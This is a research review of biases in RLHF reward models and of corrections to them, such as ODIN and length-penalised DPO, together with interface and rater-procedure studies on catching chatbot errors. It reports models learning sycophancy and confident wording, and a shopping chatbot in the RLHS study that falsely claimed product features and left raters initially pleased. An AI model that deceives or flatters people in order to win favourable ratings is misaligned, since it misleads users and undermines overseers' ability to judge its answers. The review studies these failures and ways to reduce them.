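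### Separating length from quality in the reward model

A reward model normally produces one score. *ODIN* (2024) introduced a reward model with two, Q for quality and L for length. In simplified form, training minimises

−ln σ(ΔQ + ΔL) + |corr(Q, tokens)| − corr(L, tokens) + overlap of Q and L

Here ΔQ and ΔL are the preferred answer's Q and L scores minus the rejected answer's. The first term makes the two scores together predict the raters' choices. The next two push Q's correlation with length towards zero and L's towards one, and the last term makes the scores rely on different parts of the model's internal representation. The developer then discards L and trains the chatbot on Q alone.

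*ODIN*'s reward model reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the correction was less complete than these figures suggest. Raters had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, and the published accuracies imply that the ordinary reward model chose it about 78% of the time and *ODIN*'s about 73%. The correlation can be close to zero even if a model usually favours the longer of two answers to the same question, because it pools answers to different questions.

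Eight students preferred answers from chatbots trained with *ODIN* to answers of similar length from chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model. The students had been told to value brevity, and nobody counted the errors they missed.

### Penalising length during training

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a chatbot on votes without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimum of RLHF to infer an answer's reward from how much more likely training has made that answer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that DPO greatly amplified a small preference for length. In one set of conversations, the preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76, but the trained model's answers were about twice as long.

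Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of α per token from the reward. The predicted chance that the chosen answer beats the rejected one then becomes

σ(β × [ln(π/π₀) for chosen − ln(π/π₀) for rejected] + α × [tokens in chosen − tokens in rejected])

With α = 0.01, an answer 50 tokens longer than its rival starts with a 62% chance of winning. If it wins, the chatbot learns less from the vote than it would if the shorter answer had won, because length already explains part of the result.

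The length penalty brought answers much closer to their original length without significantly changing how often GPT-4 preferred them. A stronger drift penalty can also keep answers short, but it limits other improvements. At the same average length, models trained with the length penalty had win rates close to 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a successor that made answers 10–40% shorter while improving performance.

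### Training on rewritten answers

Other corrections add new examples to the reward model's training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer to the rewritten one.

This reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in general accuracy. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattering agreement. Every new pair puts the feature in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalize the feature rather than ignore it, which is a mistake for lists because people often prefer them.

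The method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require naming the style features in advance. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of these qualities at a time. The researchers also pair two existing answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Because neither answer is relevant, the reward model should learn to ignore their differences in length or layout. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, by up to 5.4%.

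### Editing a finished reward model

Methods from 2026 can remove a bias without retraining. Fein and colleagues pass answers with and without a feature through a reward model and average its internal states for each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from the internal state h of every answer before the model scores it:

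h′ = h − (p · h)p

The edit reduced both the older reward model's bias toward padding and the newer models' excessive penalty for it. It also reduced the penalty for hedging. After the edit, the models scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers higher on questions where they had not. A chatbot trained on these scores would be rewarded for hedging where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Sycophancy was harder to remove because no single direction captured it.

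Liu and colleagues edit only the final weights of the reward model, after estimating which features most affect its scores on a new dataset. On Chatbot Arena pairs where the voter had preferred the plainer answer, their method raised average agreement with the voter from 33% to 51%, compared with 38% for the better of two retraining methods. The edited models no longer strongly favoured polished answers, but on average they predicted these votes no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 5 judged that two small chatbots selected or trained with an edited reward model gave less wordy and less sycophantic answers of similar quality.

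### Removing one bias can strengthen another

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports that a length penalty can make a chatbot more confident and less accurate. The researchers trained a small Llama model with an ordinary reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy.

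One likely reason is that hedges take up words, and reward models tend to score answers higher without them. Dropping hedges is bad for error detection because assertive wording seems to make errors easier to miss. The result comes from one small chatbot and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ for other models.

Developers could easily overlook such a change. The paper proves that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, because the outcome also depends on the chatbot the developer then trains. It reviewed 30 published corrections, and none was published with enough evidence to rule this out. It recommends training chatbots on the corrected reward and measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of their new answers.

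### Removing length can remove completeness

A longer answer may be padded, or it may contain something the shorter one lacks. Soumik (2026) built pairs of both kinds for *Judging the Judges*. In 50 pairs, the longer answer was about 2.8 times the length of the other but added no facts. Another 25 paired a complete answer with a cut version of it, and the complete answer was about 2.5 times as long. A correction based only on word count would treat the two kinds almost identically.

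Suppose one answer about a drug lists all five warning signs in 300 tokens and another lists only two in 120. Park and colleagues' penalty of 0.01 per token would lower the longer answer's reward by 1.8 points relative to the shorter one's. Raters would have to prefer the longer answer 86% of the time for the two to earn the same reward. A developer who wants answers to include all five warnings has to measure completeness separately, for example by checking each answer against a list of required points.

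This may help explain why adjusting the French rankings for length and other features made them agree less with benchmarks. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* points out that many questions have no single right length and proposes stating the desired length in the instruction.

### Replacing raters with model judges

A developer could instead discard the human votes and have a language model compare the answers. Soumik tested five models, now old, on the padded pairs and on pairs with the same content in plain prose and in formatted text. The table gives the share of choices for the padded or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference.

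| Judge | Formatted over plain | Padded over original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise comparison, but the largest gaps are big enough to take seriously. Prompting the models to reason step by step before choosing reduced Claude's score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60.

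Many model judges prefer longer answers, but not all do. Claude slightly preferred the unpadded answers, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. When the longer answer was actually more complete, all five models chose it over the cut version at least 88% of the time. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compared spoken conversations, model judges favoured longer responses by 17.3 points and human judges by 12.9.

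*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and model judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a study in which models penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not, so replacing human raters with models could reward confident wording even more.

### Missed errors stay missed

Suppose a rater compares four pairs of answers, each with one right answer and one wrong one. The rater rejects an answer if they notice an error in it. If they notice no error, they choose the longer answer, or the one with more convincing details if the lengths are equal. A perfect length correction would show which answers this rater would have chosen if length had no influence.

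| Pair | Longer answer | Rater notices the error? | Rater's choice | Corrected choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong one | Yes | Right | Right |
| 2 | Wrong one | No | Wrong | Tie |
| 3 | Right one | No | Right | Tie |
| 4 | Same length | No, believes an invented statistic | Wrong | Wrong |

The correction removes all the influence of length, but the labels are no more accurate. Counting a tie as half, they are right on two of the four pairs both before and after the correction. In pairs 2 and 3, the rater's preference depended only on length, so removing its influence leaves a tie. In pair 4, the answers were the same length, so the correction changes nothing and a reward model would still learn to favour the invented statistic. The correction would improve the labels if the missed errors were mostly in the longer answers, and make them worse if the longer answers were mostly right.

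Corrections can do more when several raters judge the same pair and some of them notice the error. Suppose the longer answer contains an error, and 30% of raters notice it and choose the shorter, correct answer. If the other 70% choose the longer answer 80% of the time, the correct answer gets 44% of the votes. Removing the effect of length would make those other raters split evenly, raising the correct answer's share to 65%. If nobody notices the error, the same correction raises that share from 20% to 50%, which is a tie.

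Knowing what the raters overlooked doesn't fully solve the problem either. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that when people judge an AI's behaviour after seeing only part of it, their feedback can fit several conflicting accounts of what they want, even if the developer knows which part they couldn't see.

Correcting a missed error requires new information from someone or something that can recognise the error. Bharadwaj and colleagues' method doesn't supply this, because each new pair repeats the rater's original verdict. If the rater rejected the right answer, the reward model is also trained to reject a version of it with added jargon. Srivastava and colleagues' method adds information from a language model about which claims are accurate, but it keeps the original votes in the training data. A model judge can also catch errors that people miss, if it has the facts or can look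 them up.

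## Which interface changes help readers catch errors?

To help someone who is reading a wrong answer now, a chatbot's designer has to change what appears on the screen rather than correct preference data. The designer could, for example, add a warning, link to sources, mark doubtful passages or make people think before they see the answer. To improve sensitivity, the change has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, not just make them stricter about every answer.

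### General warnings

ChatGPT displays a standing notice that it can make mistakes. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar notice on 419 people. For the study, GPT-3.5 wrote a true answer, a subtly false one and a blatantly false one to each of 54 questions. One question was what colour the sun looks from space. The true answer was white, the subtly false one was pale violet, and the blatantly false one was neon green, which space agencies were supposedly keeping secret.

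Each participant rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a scale of 1 to 5. For about half of the participants, every answer came with a notice that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| | True answers | Subtly false answers | Blatantly false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Average rating, with warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
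| Error detection rate, no warning | – | 25% | 48% |
| Error detection rate, with warning | – | 32% | 57% |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers but not of true ones, so it seems to have improved sensitivity rather than just making people stricter. This is surprising because the same warning appeared on every answer. Perhaps it made people read more carefully and so notice errors in the false answers.

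The warning helped only slightly, and people still missed most of the subtle errors. The conditions also favoured the warning, since two-thirds of the answers were false. A chatbot that is usually right would show the warning mostly on correct answers, and users might learn to ignore it. The warning made people click "dislike" on false answers more often, but had no significant effect on how often they clicked "like" or "share".

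A German experiment with 508 people tested a disclaimer only on correct answers, so it can't show whether a disclaimer helps people notice false ones. Participants read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and half of them also read a disclaimer about the chatbot's unknown data sources and possible quality problems. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. This is consistent with Nahar and colleagues' finding that their warning didn't change ratings of true answers. More than half of the participants in the German experiment failed a check on whether they remembered what they had read about the data sources, although excluding them didn't change the result.

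Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether a reminder changes which advice people follow. Their 400 participants answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They first answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the LSAT questions, the advice was right half the time.

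One group saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it. On the LSAT questions, this group followed wrong advice less often than people who saw plain advice, and followed right advice slightly more often. The reminder did not make people better at choosing which advice to follow in the jar task, and it did not significantly raise the number of correct final answers on either task. There were only two LSAT questions, so the benefit may depend on the particular arguments in them.

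A general warning is easy to add, so even a small benefit could make it worthwhile. But it may have no effect, like the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button to check the answer.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Readers can catch an error by noticing a flaw in an answer's explanation or by opening its sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. People agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

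The participants then retried the same questions using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 3 of 47 cases and kept their original answer in the rest. Yet their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

Opening sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant discovered this only after checking the sources. Contradictions also made people suspicious. Another participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, and kept asking until they reached the right answer.

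Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, using an invented chatbot called Theta. Theta was wrong on half of the questions. Its answers came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three links. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves. The table shows how often they agreed with Theta, and the sensitivity and leniency calculated from those rates.

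| What Theta showed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

Sensitivity starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

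Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Averaged over answers with and without links, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 7. Readers in Palod and colleagues' study gained more from seeing a model's full reasoning, perhaps because they could check a step in a calculation on the page, which they couldn't have done with a population figure.

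Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, they lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 points and raised acceptance of right ones by about 4, although the smaller change could be due to chance. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. For wrong answers without an explanation, confidence was 5.4 on a seven-point scale with links and 4.9 without them.

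Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who ignored the links and about 20% when there were no links. Some of this difference may be because careful people open more links. People who opened a link still accepted almost two-thirds of the wrong answers.

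These results show the effect of good links, since Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. Li and Aral found that links raise trust even when they are broken or invented, so adding links without checking them could easily do harm.

Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

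The researchers hadn't planted these contradictions, and those three questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons. Still, the result suggests an interface could help by pointing out contradictions, since most people accepted the wrong answer even when the evidence against it was in the same paragraph. It also shows a risk in making explanations more coherent, as training did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

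### Marking doubtful text

Software can estimate which parts of an answer are unreliable and colour them. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose the car with more cargo space for its length. In their first experiment, people worked about twice as fast with a language model as with a search engine. But on a question where the model often gave the wrong cargo space, 47% of the people using it chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked the model about it again.

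In a second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on GPT-3. One group saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Another group also saw the remaining measurements in green, and a third saw no colours. On the question where the model was likely to be wrong, 26% chose the right car without colours, 53% with red alone and 58% with red and green. On the two routine questions, accuracy was similar in all three groups.

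The colours worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people whose first query covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with colours asked a meaningful follow-up, compared with 2 of 19 without. This took some extra time, but people rated the tool about as reliable with colours as without.

The experiment's design made the colours unusually useful. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the last question, so the likely errors appeared in red and asking again gave the right answer. In ordinary use, models sometimes assign high confidence to a wrong number. The experiment didn't measure how many errors people would miss if those numbers appeared in green.

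Bo and colleagues used similar probabilities to highlight uncertain words in GPT-4o's advice, with less success. On LSAT questions, the highlights led people to follow less of the wrong advice. People also tended to follow less of the right advice, though that drop could be due to chance. An unusual word can have a low probability even when the model's confidence in the claim is high, so the highlights may have marked the wrong words. People also couldn't ask the model follow-up questions.

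Bo and colleagues judged these changes by dividing the share of right advice that people follow by the share of wrong advice they follow. This ratio can rise when people become stricter about following advice, even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong advice. Suppose people follow 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, a ratio of 1.5. If they then follow only 30% and 15%, the ratio rises to 2, but sensitivity stays at 0.51. A higher ratio with highlighting would therefore be weak evidence that it helped, and the rise in this experiment wasn't significant.

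### Hiding doubtful text

Software that can identify a doubtful claim can remove it instead of marking it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared the two approaches in a study of 148 employees of their company. Each person read four AI-written biographies of little-known people. On average, 43% of the facts in the original biographies were wrong.

One group read the original text. Others saw wrong facts highlighted in orange, or correct facts highlighted in blue. The remaining versions either left out the wrong facts or made them vague, for example by replacing a move "to Paris in 1950" with a move to another country in the 1950s. After reading each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page.

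| Version of the biography | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 58% | 3.2 |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.2 |
| Correct facts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.3 |
| Wrong facts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.9 |
| Wrong facts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.9 |

People judged statements significantly better when the wrong facts were missing or vague than when they were highlighted, but none of the four altered versions differed significantly from the original. Removing the wrong facts or making them vague significantly raised trust compared with the other three versions.

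It is strange that highlighting did poorly, because the highlights were based on the same human fact-checks as the answer key. Someone who rejected every highlighted fact and accepted the rest would have judged every statement correctly. Perhaps people took the orange highlights to mean "be careful" instead of "this is wrong", and then didn't check. Fewer of the people who saw highlights opened Wikipedia, although that difference could be due to chance.

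Removing an error protects readers but doesn't help them catch errors. The higher trust in this experiment was justified because the researchers had dealt with every fact the checkers labelled wrong. Real software would miss some errors and remove some true facts. Suppose an answer contains 90 true facts and ten wrong ones, and the software removes nine of the true facts and seven of the wrong ones. The reader still sees three errors, with no sign that anything is doubtful.

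Even so, a reader who believed all three remaining errors would be misled less often than someone who believed half of the original ten. Hiding doubtful text can therefore be worthwhile even if it makes the remaining errors harder to notice. The lost facts matter more when omitting them is dangerous, for example if the software removes a true warning about a drug.

### Making people think first

Warnings and highlights don't help people who ignore them. In medicine, *cognitive forcing* means interrupting a quick judgement, for example with a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, not a language model, identified that ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the photographs.

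In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made them choose before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Performance did not differ significantly between the three forcing designs.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
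| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people who saw a wrong suggestion still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right. The published averages suggest, as a rough estimate, that they found the right ingredient on those questions about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. A small loss on the many right suggestions would cancel out a large gain on the few wrong ones. If only a tenth of the suggestions had been wrong, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy from about 66% to 63% at the same rates.

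Buçinca and colleagues report that people least liked the designs that most reduced overreliance, but the evidence for this is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but they didn't find the task harder, and the drops in trust and in willingness to use the system were often small enough to be due to chance. Participants who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a design helps people catch errors.

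The researchers also checked whether forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. On the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, only those people improved significantly. But when the AI was wrong, both groups correctly identified the ingredient to remove much more often. The rate rose from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy thinking hard and from 9% to 26% among the others.

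Experiments with language models have had less clear results. Bo and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for an answer without stating it, so people had to infer the recommendation. They rejected more of the wrong advice on both tasks but took significantly longer, and on the jar task they also ignored more good advice by one of the three definitions of reliance. Everyone had already answered alone, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, so the result shows only the added effect of leaving the AI's answer unstated.

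*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five longer writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if an important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

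People who identified assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the what-if questions missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but no group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". People found the what-if questions more helpful, which is another reason to distrust satisfaction ratings. GPT-4o wrote suggested answers to the questions about assumptions, so those questions may have helped by giving people information about the plan, and not just by making them think.

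In the study's adjusted analysis, however, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who identified assumptions as for people who were asked no questions. Ghosh and colleagues describe this analysis as consistent with the simple averages, but it ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order and reverses which tasks were harder. They may have accidentally coded accurate feedback as inaccurate in this analysis. If so, questions about assumptions roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback, but the published results are too inconsistent to rely on.

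*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) measured what students learned from three designs meant to encourage reflection. Students learned the most with guided hints, but they judged their own understanding most accurately with a more demanding design. The design that teaches people the most may therefore not be the best at showing them when to doubt themselves, though the study didn't measure how many AI errors students missed.

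The table shows the effects of these changes. Some studies measured agreement and others measured correct answers, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable.

| Change | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers | Effort for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning (Nahar and colleagues) | Detected 6 to 9 points more often | No detectable change | Almost none |
| Reminder to verify (Bo and colleagues) | Followed less often on LSAT questions | Followed slightly more often on LSAT questions | Almost none |
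| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Accepted about 7 points more often | Accepted about 9 points more often | Reading a paragraph |
| Links to good sources (Kim and colleagues) | Accepted about 8 points less often | Accepted about 4 points more often, possibly by chance | Opening and reading the sources |
| Colours on doubtful figures (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Correct choices rose from 26% to 53% or 58% | No clear change | Asking again |
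| Highlights on uncertain words (Bo and colleagues) | Followed less often on LSAT questions | Perhaps followed less often | Interpreting the highlights |
| Doubtful text removed or made vague (Do and Geyer) | Fewer errors reach the reader | Some true facts lost if the software makes mistakes | None |
| Choosing first, waiting or clicking for advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | Followed 16 points less often | About 5 points fewer correct choices, a rough estimate | An extra choice, a 30-second wait or a click |
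| Answer left unstated (Bo and colleagues) | Followed less often | Perhaps followed less often | Working out the answer, which takes significantly longer |
| Questions about assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Perhaps fewer errors missed | No significant change | At least one question per task |

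## Which rating procedures help paid evaluators catch errors?

Users can ignore a warning or a link, but paid raters have to follow instructions. A developer can therefore change who judges the answers, how much time they have, what they are asked and what help they get.

### Expertise, time and pay

The accuracy ratings in *Style Over Substance* suggest that experts notice more errors in well-written answers than crowd workers do. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers also rated empathy systematically higher than experts did, and the two groups' ratings agreed only weakly (a median of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement).

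But presentation can also sway experts. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to reward long answers and answers with many references, even when the references were outdated or irrelevant. One question in the last round was about a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly answered that the charter did not exist, but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. The researchers considered this list misleading speculation, but none of the evaluators reported it.

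Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. Their study is too weak to establish this because it had three evaluators and no comparison group, and both the questions and the rating forms changed every round. After a mistake in pasting the citations, the researchers also dropped the criteria about sources from the first round, which could explain why evaluators paid more attention to references in the second round.

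Giving evaluators more time may not help much. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), OpenAI's contractors reviewed code written by ChatGPT, some of it with planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' Python programming experience, spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code, yet they caught fewer planted bugs than language models did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was the contractors' short reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

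*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports a fact-checking experiment in which the time people took barely correlated with their accuracy (0.10). Extra time could still help, because people may have been slow when they were struggling. A proper test would randomly assign raters different time limits for the same answers, which none of these studies did.

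Practice may matter more than the rating procedure. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid crowd workers checked individual sentences from Gemini's answers. Without AI help, they were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in a later one, after the same pool of workers had gained experience. Some of the improvement could have come from weaker workers dropping out.

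Combining several ratings also helped. In the first wave, taking the majority verdict raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. But a majority vote can catch fewer errors than a single rater when most raters miss them. If each of five independent raters has a 40% chance of catching an error, the majority catches it only 32% of the time. If one objection were enough to reject an answer, the five raters would catch the error 92% of the time. But if each rater also wrongly rejects 20% of correct answers, this rule would reject 67% of them.

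To pay evaluators for accuracy, developers need to know which verdicts are accurate. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that preference data has no true label for each item. Developers can instead hide *golden questions*, whose answers they already know, among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested this with 90 annotators, who received a bonus only if they answered the golden questions correctly. The results suggest that realistic golden questions better identify careful annotators. To address the effects of presentation, developers could use golden questions that pair a plain right answer with a polished wrong one.

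Clear instructions may matter more than bonuses. In an image-labelling experiment, *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) found that clear rules raised accuracy by 24 percentage points and a bonus raised it by 2. The bonus had no significant effect on people given incomplete or vague instructions. Judging a long AI answer is a different task, but a bonus is unlikely to help there either if raters don't know what counts as an error.

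### Asking more specific questions

A developer could ask raters to score accuracy and style separately, so that style doesn't affect the accuracy score, but people find it hard to keep the two apart. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked irrelevant answers as less factual, and the academics in Oliveira and colleagues' study often confused correctness with depth. One academic complained that "the data is not fully justified as the response is too brief", although the answer was clear and complete.

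Raters may do better when asked a narrower question. McAleese and colleagues' contractors, who compared reviews of faulty code, agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug. Checking whether a review mentions a particular bug is easier than judging whether the review is good. But this approach only works for errors that somebody has already found.

Raters can also check one claim at a time, which stops them from skipping most of a long answer. Jain and colleagues asked about single sentences, mainly because the right verdict was easier to establish for a sentence than for a whole answer. Their raters were still wrong about a quarter of the time at first. The study did not compare this with rating whole answers, so it doesn't show how much the narrower task helped.

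Asking raters to mark the exact words that are wrong produces inconsistent results. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same longer summaries. Their agreement was 0.20 under strict scoring and 0.34 under lenient scoring, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical marks). In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), the researchers checked 108 errors marked by crowd workers who had passed a qualification task, and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct.

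A developer could also have a language model rewrite both answers in the same plain style before raters compare them. No published experiment appears to have tested this with human raters. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested a similar method with model judges, which tend to favour their own answers. Rewriting both answers in an attractive style reduced one measure of this bias from 8.4% to 7.2% for a small model, and a humorous style reduced it to 5.9%. Most of the bias remained, perhaps because the judges also preferred the content of their own answers.

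A test with human raters would need a check that rewriting leaves the claims unchanged, because the rewriting model might correct an error, add a new one or remove a hedge that marked a claim as doubtful. Even with a perfect rewrite, raters who can't see the error would still have to guess, as they would with a length correction.

### Rating answers after the consequences are known

Raters can judge an answer better once they know what happened to someone who relied on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that give shopping advice. For example, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot has the list of features. If it falsely says that a television has 8K, the customer may be pleased with the advice until the television arrives and turns out not to have it.

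The researchers trained two versions of a small Llama model using feedback from a larger language model instead of human raters. The larger model gave feedback on one version right after the conversation, and on the other after a simulation of the purchase had shown whether the product met the customer's needs. Two hundred people then each used one of the two chatbots to choose a product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
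|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one was far more misleading. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no detectable relationship to how much customers benefited. A developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

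Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product, so training doesn't reward exaggeration. Training this way also improved the chatbot's score on a general test of hallucination from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback lowered it to 0.43.

The method works best when an error has consequences that someone can observe or simulate. In the experiment, a table of product features showed whether the customer had bought the right product. A wrong date in a history answer may never cause a problem the reader notices, and a simulation could reveal the mistake only if it contained the correct date.

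### Critiques written by models

A language model can help raters by listing possible errors for them to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave people unlimited time to find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to notice. Half of the reviews came from people working alone, and the other half from people who saw up to eight critiques written by a model.

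Reviewers found the deliberate flaws 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them, and took little extra time. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the objections valid when reviewers had critiques and 73% when they didn't. The number of valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The critiques helped reviewers find more real flaws without making their objections much less reliable, but reviewers still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

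McAleese and colleagues trained a critic model, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only in the folder "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT found that someone could get around this check with a folder such as "/safedir_private", which begins with the same characters.

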